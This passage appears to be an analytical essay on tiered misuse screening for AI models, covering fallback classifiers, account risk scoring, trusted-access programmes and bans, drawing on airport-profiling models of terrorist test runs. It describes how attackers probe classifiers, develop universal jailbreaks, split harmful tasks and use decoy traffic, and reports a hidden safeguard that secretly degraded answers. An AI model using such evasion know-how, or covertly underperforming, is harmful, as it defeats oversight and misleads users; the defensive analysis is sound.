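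Fallback means answering the query with a less capable model. Harmless users flagged by mistake still get help, so each false positive does less harm. But harmful users get help too, so fallback protects only to the extent that the weaker model is less dangerous. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) points out that in Anthropic's own attack tests of a later version, Fable 5.1, every successful attack got its harmful answers from the fallback model rather than the stronger one.

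Anthropic charges users for some requests that its classifiers block before the model has written anything. According to its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, users pay if the biology or distillation classifiers block the request, but not if the cybersecurity classifiers do. (Distillation means training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities.) Anthropic charges in order to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and does so only in the categories where it finds false positives rarest. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, 100,000 blocked prompts of 1,000 tokens each would cost $1,000, which would discourage a hobbyist but do little to deter a government.

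Human reviewers can examine a flag more carefully, but they can see only a small share of traffic. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic helps reviewers choose which conversations to examine. After each response, the system prompts the model that wrote it for a short safety assessment, with the kind of harm and a priority score for human review. This takes little computing because the model has already processed the conversation. At a 1% false positive rate, Fable 5's assessments caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged and 94% of those it had rated high priority. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, which may miss the same kinds of misuse as the model. But Zhang and colleagues also report that since June 2026 the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods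 had missed.

The priority score is essential at this scale. If 1% of ten million harmless exchanges a day went to human review, and each took five minutes, the provider would need more than 1,000 reviewers. For business customers who keep their own records, Anthropic plans to leave human review to the customer by default. That protects privacy, but it would be a weak check on a customer who is misusing the model.

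Suspending an account is the most severe of these responses, and it needs much stronger evidence than one flag. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card gives the severity and frequency of harmful requests as the grounds for a ban. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published how many flags lead to a suspension or how often suspensions turn out to be mistakes.

### How Fable 5's fallback worked

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, along with Claude Mythos 5. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations. In its launch post, Anthropic said that when Fable 5's classifiers detected a request related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer instead and the user would be told. Anthropic diverted most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones.

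The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memories, so text the user never typed can trigger a fallback. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Switching back may trigger another fallback, because the original request is still in the conversation. One false positive near the start can therefore affect many later answers.

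Anthropic said fallbacks occur in under 5% of sessions. As The Hacker News (2026) notes, this figure includes correct fallbacks, so it is an upper limit on disruption and not a false positive rate. It is also hard to compare with rates per exchange. If every session had 20 exchanges and each affected session had one flag, 5% of sessions would be 0.25% of exchanges, five times the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues reported for Anthropic's newer screening system. Biologists and security specialists would have fallbacks far more often than the average user.

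Many of the false positives were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the classifiers block even though they are probably harmless. The margin makes harmful requests less likely to get through, and an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier may reach only something harmless. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

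In a later post, Anthropic set out four categories of security work:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
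| Benign | Debugging, log analysis, incident response | Allow, apart from false positives |

The second category is the hardest for a classifier, because an authorised test and a real attack can involve identical requests. They differ in who is asking and whether the system's owner has agreed, and the exchange may contain no reliable evidence of either. Better classifiers alone can't solve this, so there is a strong case for checking people as well as queries.

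The safeguards did well in Anthropic's tests. Fable 5 made no progress on a set of cyberattack tasks when the system blocked flagged requests instead of using fallback, though nobody in that test tried to evade the classifiers. In over 1,000 hours, paid attackers found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards such a jailbreak in a brief initial test.

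Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models. It had learned that Amazon researchers had gotten Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so it suspended access for everyone until July 1. Anthropic found in tests that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration.

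Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and acknowledged that it would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. By Anthropic's own account, attackers could get the same help elsewhere. The classifier may have been needed to get the model back on sale, but Anthropic's evidence suggests that it prevented little harm.

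### Complaints and failed tests

Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, found that Fable 5 sent his routine work on incident response, attack detection and basic forensics to Opus 4.8, according to a CSO article reposted on longform.social. Anthropic later listed incident response as benign. His account comes from initial testing, but it suggests that the classifiers responded more to the subject of security than to signs of an attack.

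*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers ran into the same problem. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, found that Fable 5 fell back to another model on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the figure was about 35%. Some tasks switched models partway. The software recorded the switch in a separate log rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had been measuring.

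Vals AI, another testing company, published two sets of scores, one with Opus 4.8 answering the questions that were refused and one counting refusals as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% by the first method and 55.56% by the second, and its rank fell from second to 94th. Each refusal can lower the score by at most one question, so the classifiers must have blocked at least 37% of the questions. That is a very high false positive rate, though Anthropic had chosen to block almost all questions of this kind.

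The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic retains exchanges for 30 days, which would have exposed the foundation's private questions.

Testers could not easily separate the effect of fallback from differences between tasks, even where they could measure it. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. But the diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest. Comparing Fable 5 with Mythos 5 avoids this problem, because the two share an underlying model and differ only in their safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding test, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%, with 20.9% of Fable 5's trials falling back. If fallback explains the whole gap, it cut the success rate on diverted trials by about 18 percentage points. However, with about 445 trials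 per model, a gap this large could arise by chance about one time in ten.

Fable 5.1 shows a similar gap on a newer version of the test. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports scores of 55.8% for Fable 5.1, 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 52.3% for Opus 5. The safeguards therefore remove more than half of the lead Fable would otherwise have over Opus, the cheaper model, on a test of ordinary programming. According to paddo, many users were convinced after Fable 5 returned in July that Anthropic had made the model worse. An outside tester showed within a day that the model was unchanged and that a classifier was diverting the hardest tasks.

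### The safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 also launched with classifiers for requests about building advanced language models, such as designing the systems that train them. Anthropic was concerned that the model would speed up other developers whose safety measures might be worse. In the original version, when a request was flagged, the system changed the model's capabilities while it was running to make it less effective at the task, instead of falling back to Opus 4.8. It did not notify the user. Anthropic disclosed this in the system card, but the launch post didn't list language model development among the topics that triggered fallback.

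Developers objected strongly, and Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026). Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and software using the model directly would receive a reason for the refusal. Anthropic said it made the original choice because people can test a visible safeguard more easily, so a visible one needs a wider margin. The spokesperson therefore warned that users might see more false positives. The programmer Simon Willison welcomed the change but wrote that it would be much better to drop this category of refusals entirely.

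Anthropic's reasoning about margins is sound but incomplete. An attacker who can see which wordings trigger a fallback can keep adjusting a request until it gets through, and a wider margin leaves more distance between that request and anything harmful. But the reasoning covers only how many harmless people a safeguard affects, and a hidden safeguard does more damage to each of them. An engineer who can see the fallback can use another model or report a mistake, but one who can't may spend days looking for a fault in their own work, or build on an answer that the system deliberately weakened.

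Hiding the response also deprives the provider of information, because people can't report false positives they don't know about. Anthropic uses such reports to narrow its classifiers. If a provider is known to weaken answers secretly, every user who gets a poor answer has reason to suspect that theirs was weakened, including the great majority whom the classifiers never flagged. For these reasons, a visible safeguard with a wider margin seems better, at least for requests that are mostly legitimate. Anthropic hasn't published how much wider the margin became, so it's unknown how many more false positives the change causes.

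Early prototypes of the hidden version also made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, with what Anthropic describes as apparent distress. The launched version did not increase signs of distress.

### What later versions changed

In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by the 85% described earlier, and began sending diverted biology requests to the newer Opus 5. People asking about symptoms or laboratory results benefited most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design were still diverted, and Anthropic continued to advise against using Fable 5 for professional biology or drug development.

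Fable 5.1 followed on September 1, with about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic describes this as a reduction in false positives, but part of it came from a change in the rules. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, which Anthropic had previously restricted, though it still isn't allowed to develop exploits for them. Requests that were correctly blocked under the old rules can therefore be allowed now without any improvement in the classifier. In the system card, Anthropic says that it chose a wider safety margin because the model was more capable, and that the safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

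In November, Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Anthropic has announced all these improvements as percentages of an earlier number of blocks, without giving that number or the share of blocked requests that were harmless. If Fable 5 had wrongly flagged one in five of a security engineer's sessions, a 60% reduction would leave one in twelve or thirteen, which is still a lot for someone who uses the model all day.

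The speed of these changes suggests that much of the original margin was unnecessary. Within two months of launch, Anthropic had removed most biology fallbacks and found that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests. Its defence is that waiting for the better classifier would have delayed Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months. Opus answered the harmless biology questions in the meantime, so the trade-off seems reasonable for most users and poor only for those who specifically needed the stronger model.

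### Stricter treatment for risky accounts

A flag is more likely to be correct when the account is riskier. In the running example, a flag has about a 1.7% chance of being correct. For a group of accounts with ten times the average rate of harmful exchanges, the chance would be about 15%, and for a vetted group with a tenth of the average rate, it would be under 0.2%. A provider that knew these rates could treat the first group much more strictly and leave the second largely alone, without changing its classifiers.

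For accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk, GPT-6 Astra refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests, and monitors use more context to detect misuse spread over several conversations. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained the model itself to adjust how much it refuses. The broader refusals therefore don't depend on a separate classifier catching each request.

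OpenAI has not made public how it decides that an account is higher risk. Neither document describes the signals it uses, the share of accounts affected, or how often the assessment is wrong. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but these figures measure the models' resistance to jailbreaks, not the accuracy of the account score.

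Anthropic reveals even less. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* mentions that the company uses "a range of account trust signals" to reduce false positives, but names none of them. Anthropic has made one simpler rule public. From September 1, newly created accounts that use Fable 5.1 through the developer interface can no longer edit the model's earlier turns while keeping the record of its reasoning, which is a known distillation technique. Existing accounts kept this ability for the time being. Account age is a sensible signal because distillers keep needing new accounts to replace banned ones, but a patient attacker can get around it by opening accounts early.

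Scoring accounts by counting their flags would tend to pick out the wrong people. Suppose a harmless user sends 1,000 exchanges a month and the system wrongly flags 0.05% of them. The expected number of flags is 0.5, and the chance of three or more is about 1.4%. In the running example, 300,000 such users would produce a month's traffic, so about 4,300 of them would reach three flags by chance. A security researcher with the same traffic but a false positive rate of 2% would collect about 20 flags a month, while someone who tried ten times to get help with a weapon would collect only eight or nine.

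A useful score would therefore have to compare each account with others doing similar work, or weigh how serious the flags are. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether their scores do either. The history of Quiet Skies, whose rules were also secret, is reason for concern. Monitoring an account more closely also produces more flags, as it does for a whole risk class, so a harmless researcher with a high score could struggle to return to normal treatment.

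### Identifying users behind a developer's account

Many people use a model through another company's product. For example, a tutoring app with 50,000 students may send all their questions to OpenAI from a single account. If one student repeatedly asks about biological weapons, OpenAI can see that the app's traffic contains harmful requests but not that they come from one person. It must then either restrict all 50,000 students or let that student continue.

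OpenAI's safety identifier is a text string that the developer sends with each request and keeps the same for each end user. The developer can create it by hashing a username or email address, which converts it into a code that doesn't reveal the original. OpenAI can then link the student's requests without knowing who the student is. It can hold back that person's output for extra checks or block them without affecting other users.

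According to the GPT-5 system card, when OpenAI sees repeated requests for harmful biological information, it recommends that developers provide an identifier for each user, and it may withdraw access from those who decline. Honest developers have a good reason to cooperate, since the identifier protects their other customers from the consequences of one person's behaviour.

The system relies on developers to assign identifiers honestly and to keep blocked users from signing up again. A dishonest developer could invent a new identifier for every request, making one heavy user look like thousands of occasional ones. If an honest developer lets people sign up with any email address, a blocked user can use a different address to get a new identifier. OpenAI can still monitor the developer's account as a whole, which would help more with the first problem than the second. OpenAI hasn't published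 how many developers send identifiers or how many abusive users the identifiers have helped it stop.

### Looser checks for vetted users

Trusted-access programmes are the AI counterpart of PreCheck, except that approved users get capabilities that ordinary users don't have at all. Anthropic released Mythos 5 first to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software. The programme grew from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

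With Mythos 5.1, Anthropic moved to two programmes that organisations can apply to, the Cyber Verification Program and the Life Sciences Verification Program. At first only US organisations could get the model. By November, Anthropic had expanded both programmes, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Each programme relaxes only some of the safeguards. A biologist in the life sciences programme gets safeguards suited to professional research, while the others, including those on cyberattacks, stay in place. This limits the damage if Anthropic approves the wrong person or someone steals an approved account.

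OpenAI's equivalent for cybersecurity is Daybreak Blue. OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced security capabilities first to a small group of testers and then to defenders in this programme. Approving the wrong person could do serious harm. In a test that reflected this level of access, Astra found two previously unknown vulnerabilities and used them to attack widely used browser software.

Vetting can establish that an organisation exists and does legitimate work, which a classifier can't learn from a single question, but it can't rule out a dishonest employee. It also favours established organisations over independent researchers, students and people in countries the programme doesn't cover, some of whom find important vulnerabilities. None of the announcements reports the share of applicants approved, how long a decision takes, or any misuse found among approved users. Without this information,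 outsiders can't judge whether the vetting is too strict or too lax.

### What researchers lose and what attackers are denied

When a provider answers flagged queries with a less capable fallback model, researchers and attackers lose the same amount of capability. If the difference between the two models is small, fallback does little harm to researchers who are wrongly flagged, but it also does little to stop attackers. A provider therefore can't consistently argue that its fallback model is almost as good for legitimate work but much less useful for harmful versions of the same work.

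For biology, the size of the difference depends on the task. On the harder part of BioMysteryBench, a test of biological data analysis, Mythos 5 scored 46.1% and Opus 4.8 scored 40%. Mythos Preview scored only 29.6%, so the test may not separate the models very precisely. But in a blind comparison of molecular biology hypotheses, Anthropic's scientists preferred those from the Mythos model about 80% of the time. A researcher who wants help analysing data may therefore lose little from fallback, while one looking for new ideas may lose a lot. Someone trying to design a new pathogen, the case that worries Anthropic most, would presumably also lose a lot.

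The protection is clearer in cybersecurity. Mythos 5 scores far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests such as exploit development, so sending those requests to Opus withholds a substantial ability. But sending log analysis and debugging to Opus slows defenders and withholds almost nothing useful from attackers. The strongest objection to Fable 5's original safeguards is therefore that they also sent ordinary defensive work to Opus, although Anthropic wanted to allow that work.

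Defenders can also switch to other models. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, founder of a company that directs queries to different AI models, said his customers wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. About 100 security leaders argued during the June suspension that it was disarming defenders while a Chinese company, Zhipu AI, filled the gap with its own model, according to Stan's *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (2026). Their letter concerned a complete ban, which is far more drastic than fallback, and no published figures show how many researchers left because of the classifiers. But Fable's safeguards do not protect a researcher who switches to a model with weaker ones, and Anthropic loses the chance to notice if an attacker makes the same switch.

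## What adversaries learn from being screened

Tiered screening treats people differently according to how risky they look, so anyone who notices which treatment they got learns something about their own score. Airport travellers, for example, know whether an officer has searched them by hand. Sometimes they could find out their level of screening before leaving home. *Airline Passenger Screening Can Be Random* (2012) discusses a news report that the bar code on a boarding pass revealed whether its holder would get a full or a limited check. An adversary can then choose a low-scoring person to carry out the attack. *Passenger Profiling and Screening for Aviation Security* (2013) notes critics' warning that attackers can also change the attributes and behaviour that a score depends on.

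### Test runs at the airport

Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002), in *Carnival Booth*, argued that selecting passengers by profile is less secure than searching them at random, because a terrorist cell can send its members on ordinary flights without weapons, see whom the officers search, and assign the attack to a member who was not searched.

Martonosi (2005), in *An Operations Research Approach to Aviation Security*, built a model to find out when this works. It has six quantities:

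- C is the probability that the system gives a terrorist a high score.
- r is the share of low-scoring travellers whom officers search thoroughly at random.
- p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the light check and the thorough check stop the attack.
- n is the number of people the cell can send on test runs.
- τ is the lowest chance of success at which the cell will go ahead.

Without a test run, a terrorist gets past screening with probability

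(1 − C)(1 − r)(1 − p₁) + [C + (1 − C)r](1 − p₂)

Martonosi assumes that scores stay the same from flight to flight. A member who gets only the light check on a test run must therefore have a low score, so C falls to 0 for him. A thorough search is less conclusive, because officers may have picked him at random. By Bayes' rule, the probability that he has a high score becomes C ÷ [C + (1 − C)r], which is 94% if C is 60% and r is 10%.

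What the cell learns about its other members depends on how well the system recognises that they belong together. In Martonosi's comparison, a five-member cell facing the same C and r has an 89% chance of finding a low scorer if the scores are independent. The chance falls to 40% if the system gives all members the same score, and sending more people then hardly helps. Her intermediate case, which averages the selection probabilities of the other two at each step, gives 72%. Chakrabarti and Strauss assumed independent scores and an unlimited supply of members, so their cell always finds a low scorer eventually.

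*How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?* (Martonosi and Barnett, 2006) reports that the September 11 hijackers made trial runs. The hijackers knew that the extra screening did not threaten their plan, so they had little reason to avoid it. They might have tried harder to keep their CAPPS scores low if the search could have found their knives. The share of hijackers whom CAPPS selected may therefore overstate how well it would have done against a group that wanted to avoid selection.

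### When a test run backfires

A test run can also show an attacker that his chances are poor. Martonosi and Barnett imagine a lone terrorist who will attack only if he has at least a 25% chance of success. The light check stops 20% of attacks like his and the thorough one stops 85%. Officers search nobody at random, and the system has a 60% chance of giving him a high score.

If he attacks without a test run, his chance of success is 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 80%, or 41%, so he goes ahead. If he makes a test run first, there is a 60% chance that officers search him thoroughly, in which case he learns that an attack would have only a 15% chance of success and gives up. Otherwise he attacks, with an 80% chance of success. His overall chance of success is then 0.4 × 80%, or 32%, so the test run makes a successful attack less likely.

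Martonosi proves that in her model a test flight never raises the probability of success for a lone terrorist or for a group whose members all get the same score. But the proof oddly assumes that the terrorist won't make a test flight unless his overall chance of later success is above his threshold, even though test flights cost almost nothing in the model.

Suppose the threshold in the example is 50% instead of 25%. A direct attack has a 41% chance of success, so the terrorist would no longer attempt one, and in Martonosi's model he doesn't make a test run either. But if test flights have no downside, he might as well take one. Four times in ten he would find that he has a low score and an 80% chance of success, and would attack. The test run would then raise the probability of a successful attack from zero to 32%. The reassuring result therefore holds only if the terrorist would have attacked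 anyway or if test runs have a downside.

Groups with independent scores can gain even if they are bold. Martonosi gives two examples with five members, a threshold of 55%, a light check that stops 20% of attacks and a thorough one that stops 50%. If the system gives each member a high score with probability 30%, test runs raise the chance of success from 71% to 79%. If that probability is 80%, the cell would succeed 56% of the time by attacking directly and 53% of the time by making test runs first, because in a third of cases officers search all five and the cell gives up. (Martonosi counts this second result as zero, since 53% is below the threshold and the cell abandons the plan. A cell that could get 56% by attacking directly would presumably just do that.)

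### When scoring still beats random selection

Suppose an airport can search a share s of its travellers thoroughly. If it picks them at random, an attacker has a probability s of a thorough search. If it searches only high scorers and the cell makes test runs, the attacker gets a thorough search only when all n members have high scores. With independent scores and a cell that never gives up, scoring is better as long as

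Cⁿ > s

Estimates of C differ so much that the result of this test depends on which one is used. From the figures in an earlier study, Martonosi derives a C of about 90% for a system that selects 5% of passengers. Scoring would then beat random selection against a cell of up to 28 people. But if the computer picked only six of the 19 hijackers while selecting 15% of passengers, C was 32%, and a cell of two would be enough to make random selection better. If the system recognises that the members are connected and gives them all the same score, any score better than chance beats random selection, whatever the size of the cell.

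The earlier example with three risk classes of queries shows the same trade-off without counting test runs. Scoring caught 79% of the harm from adversaries who stay in their classes but only 50% from those who move to the low-risk class, against 52% for random selection. If m is the chance that an adversary can move, scoring catches

79.3% − 29.3% × m

This is above 52% as long as m is below 93%. The detection rates of the two tiers cancel out of the comparison, and in general scoring is better if

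m < 1 − 1 ÷ lift

Here 73.3% of the harm and 5% of the traffic get the thorough check, so the lift is 14.7.

Real traveller scores have had much lower lifts, so their limits on movement are lower. The two lift estimates for CAPPS, 3.5 and 2.1, give limits of 71% and 52%. The container software that Wein and colleagues modelled, with a lift of 1.7, has a limit of 40%.

The chance of moving, m, should be weighted by damage. If 90% of adversaries are careless people who will never change their scores, but the other 10% can move and would do 95% of the damage, then m is 95% and random selection is slightly better. This matters to AI providers because the people most able to use advice about weapons may also be the most careful.

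Moving usually puts the adversary at some disadvantage, however, which favours scoring. *The Paradox of Misaligned Profiling* (Holt, Kydd and colleagues, 2014) analyses a game in which attackers choose what type of person to recruit, and some types are more likely than others to complete an attack once past the checkpoint. In equilibrium, defenders search the more reliable types more often and attackers tend to send less reliable ones, so profiling makes an attack less likely to work even when the attacker avoids a search. In the three-class example, scoring lets through 50% of the harm from an adversary who has moved, and random selection lets through 48%. If moving made the adversary 4% less likely to succeed once past screening, scoring would do as well as random selection against adversaries who move and far better against all others.

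RAND's *Costs, Benefits, and Efficiency of Aviation Security Measures* (2012) similarly concludes that trusted-traveller programmes such as PreCheck can improve security even if some attackers get into them, provided that the airport uses the savings to screen everyone else better and that many travellers take part. For example, if the detection rate falls by ten percentage points in the light lane and rises by five in the standard lane, overall detection improves as long as fewer than a third of attackers get into the light lane.

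### Better screening for everyone

An agency can spend its money on better information about travellers or on better screening, a choice that *Optimal Allocation of Resources in Airport Security* (2014) analyses as a game between a government and a terrorist. Martonosi and Barnett give a simple argument for screening. If random searches are rare, the probability that a checkpoint stops an attacker is approximately

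Q = p₁ + C × (p₂ − p₁)

Every traveller goes through the light check, including those who then get a thorough search, so a better light check that adds one percentage point to both p₁ and p₂ raises Q by a full point. Improving the score or the thorough search by one point adds less. With their rough guesses of 50% for C, 20% for p₁ and 50% for p₂, Q is 35%. Raising it to 40% takes an improvement of five points in the light check, ten in the thorough search, or 17 in the accuracy of the score.

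The case for basic screening is even stronger when the adversary has made test runs. For a terrorist who knows that he has a low score, C is zero and only p₁ remains. In the three-class example, a ten-point improvement in the first tier helps far more against an adversary who can move than a five-point improvement in the second:

| Policy | Harm caught if nobody can move | Half can move | 90% can move | Everyone can move |
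|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 52% | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| Scoring | 79% | 65% | 53% | 50% |
| Scoring, second tier catches 95% instead of 90% | 83% | 67% | 53% | 50% |
| Scoring, first tier catches 60% instead of 50% | 82% | 71% | 62% | 60% |

Martonosi also averaged the chance of a successful attack over a wide range of values for the other quantities. When the light check stopped at least 80% of attacks, the average was below 5% however poor the scores were. She weighted all combinations equally because nobody knew the true values, so the exact percentages mean little. Improving a check that everyone goes through can also be expensive.

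A modest improvement in screening can prevent more successful attacks than its size suggests, because it also deters some attackers. Martonosi and Barnett assume that the minimum chance of success terrorists require before attacking is spread evenly between 25% and 75%. When Q, the probability that screening stops an attack, is 35%, an attack has a 65% chance of success. That is enough for 80% of terrorists to attempt one, so the overall probability of a successful attack is 0.80 × 65%, or 52%. Raising Q by five points, to 40%, cuts the chance of success to 60%. Only 70% of terrorists then make an attempt, and the overall probability falls by ten points, to 42%.

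The doubling depends on an invented spread of thresholds, and a terrorist who gives up on planes may attack something else, just as someone who gives up on one AI provider can try another. But Chakrabarti and Strauss left out deterrence, which makes their conclusion too pessimistic if terrorists care about failing.

At an AI provider, the closest thing to basic screening is the model's own training to refuse, which applies to every user whatever their account score. OpenAI tested GPT-5's reasoning model without its other safeguards, using difficult prompts from biology experts who had tried to get dangerous information. The model responded safely to 92.1% of the prompts, compared with 82.9% for the older model o3. An improvement like this still works against an adversary who has learned how to get a harmless-looking account score.

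### How test runs differ for queries

An AI provider's users usually see less than travellers do. They can see whether a request was refused, but not necessarily which check refused it or whether an allowed request came close to being refused. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), trusted outside testers got feedback on blocking decisions at different stages, which let them look for weak points "far more systematically" than ordinary access would have. Four private organisations tested Astra with this advantage, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for seriousness. Still, the testers' experience is a good reason to tell ordinary users that a request was refused but not which tier refused it. Hiding the refusal as well would reveal even less, but it would harm honest users, as Fable 5's hidden safeguard did.

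Testing the screening is also riskier for an adversary querying an AI model than for a terrorist taking a test flight. The terrorist carries no weapon on that flight, so even a perfect search finds nothing. The adversary can ask harmless questions too, but learns little from the answers about whether a harmful request would get through. To learn that, the adversary has to send something close to the real request, which may be flagged. An adversary who keeps trying can therefore end up in a higher risk class, so Martonosi's assumption of a fixed score fails here, and the error favours the defender.

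Under OpenAI's rules for Astra, repeated attempts to chain exploits together or to get usable help with biological weapons can push an account over a risk threshold. OpenAI may then review the account more closely, apply its stricter treatment for risky accounts, restrict access to the most dangerous capabilities, or ban the account.

On the other hand, a user can query a model many more times than a terrorist can take a flight. The Astra system card lists repeated attempts among the threats that OpenAI plans for, along with reusable jailbreaks, stolen trusted accounts and "fragmented workflows", in which a user combines permissible steps from several sessions, accounts or products into something harmful. Each makes it easier for an adversary to learn about the screening or to exploit what they have learned. Decoy traffic can also fill the second tier, leaving less capacity to check harmful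 exchanges.

### What repeated attempts cost

OpenAI's 2025 tests of GPT-5 give some idea of how often attackers are blocked for each jailbreak they report. People attacking the model through testing company Gray Swan's platform made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 reports of jailbreaks, about one for every 102 attempts. The system blocked them once every four messages on average. If each attempt took at least one message, attackers were blocked at least 25 times per report on average.

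Most of those reports were probably not successes against the complete system. OpenAI reviewed 60 of them, ten from each of six types. Its output monitor would have blocked 58, and the other two were grading mistakes. Even with none of the 58 getting through, the true share of reports that would succeed against the complete system could be as high as 5%. At 5%, one success would take about 2,000 attempts and 500 blocks. The uncertainty is larger still, because jailbreaks of the same type tend to work or fail together.

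Skilled attackers needed a lot of time as well. OpenAI hired 19 people with doctoral training in biology to attack the model for ten days. In about 380 hours they reported 46 potential jailbreaks, or one about every eight hours. Only three contained specific information that OpenAI considered practically useful for developing weapons, or one per 127 hours, and the monitor would have blocked those three too. About half the attackers had substantial experience attacking OpenAI's models, and they shared their discoveries in a chat channel. An inexperienced person working alone would probably have needed longer.

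The UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak that evaded every layer. The institute had information that ordinary attackers lack, including the design of the monitors and their written reasoning. OpenAI was fixing the weakness when it published the results, and argued that anyone developing the jailbreak in practice would have set off numerous flags and eventually lost their account. That is plausible given the block rate in the Gray Swan tests, but it is an untested prediction about enforcement.

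Whether these burdens are heavy enough depends on whether the adversary faces them once or for every answer. At the running example's recall of 85.5%, an adversary whose attempts are independent is flagged about six times for each harmful answer they get, so a project that needs 50 such answers would produce about 300 flags. OpenAI expects that causing severe biological harm would take weeks or months of persistent requests, so it relies partly on refusals, blocks and bans to wear down people who try.

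A universal jailbreak removes most of that protection. The adversary is flagged while developing it, but may then get answer after answer without being flagged again. This is like the terrorist cell discovering a low-scoring member, except that other people can copy a jailbreak. This is why OpenAI made preventing universal jailbreaks the main focus of its biological safeguards. It is also why providers' speed in fixing them matters, since each fix forces adversaries to develop a new jailbreak and be flagged again.

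Success rates per attempt can hide how much persistence helps. OpenAI also tested Astra with automated attackers that adapt to the model's answers, and counted the defence as successful only if the model withstood every attempt within a given budget. Astra did better than earlier models by this stricter measure. The test covered only the model, not the monitors or bans that an attacker would also face.

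### How providers can make learning more expensive

Bans work best when adversaries are blocked much more often than harmless users. The Gray Swan attackers had one in four messages blocked, while a harmless user in the running example has one in 2,000 blocked. Suppose a provider divides each account's messages into runs of 20 and suspends the account if three or more in a run are blocked. If blocks are independent, this rule would suspend 91% of accounts with the attackers' block rate by their 20th message. It would suspend about two of 300,000 harmless users a month if each sent 1,000 messages.

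That is far better than counting flags over a whole month, which would pick out about 4,300 of the same users. But a security researcher whose harmless messages trigger blocks 2% of the time would still have roughly a 30% chance of suspension each month. The provider would need to review such cases or give researchers vetted access to the model.

A ban deters an attacker only to the extent that a new account is hard to get. Under this invented rule, an attacker who had one in four messages blocked would lose an account about every 12 messages. Making as many attempts as the Gray Swan testers did would use up at least 2,400 accounts. That would stop most individuals, but the Chinese laboratories' campaign against Anthropic used ten times as many. Identity and payment checks make each new account harder to get. They also help the provider to recognise accounts that belong together. This moves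 the provider from Martonosi's independent case towards the linked one, where the chance of finding a low-risk member fell from 89% to 40%. OpenAI says it has measures against banned users who return through other accounts, but hasn't published how often they work.

Bans do little to stop adversaries who split a harmful task into exchanges that each look harmless, because those exchanges produce few flags. For this reason, OpenAI assesses Astra's cybersecurity risk across whole operations and campaigns. A review across conversations should include some accounts with low scores, since a score based on single exchanges would also miss split tasks.

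Vetted accounts need the most protection, because taking one over is a direct way into a lower-risk class. In OpenAI's tests of writing demonstration exploits, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks under its standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue access. OpenAI therefore gives individual members only standard access unless they turn on stronger account security. It also limits what a stolen account can do. Even with Daybreak Blue access, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a broader test of advanced cybersecurity work.

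## Random checks as a defence and as a measurement

An adversary who has learned to look harmless faces only the first tier, unless the provider also sends some harmless-looking exchanges to the second. If the provider picks these at random, no adversary can be sure of avoiding the second tier. Random checks can also help the provider estimate how many harmful exchanges the first tier misses.

### The square-root rule

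Press (2009), in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, asked how an inspector should use risk scores when inspections are random draws. In his model, one person in a population of N is a criminal, and person i is the criminal with known probability pᵢ. The inspector draws one person at a time, picking person i with probability qᵢ, and keeps no record of past inspections, so the same person can be drawn again. The search ends when the inspector draws the criminal.

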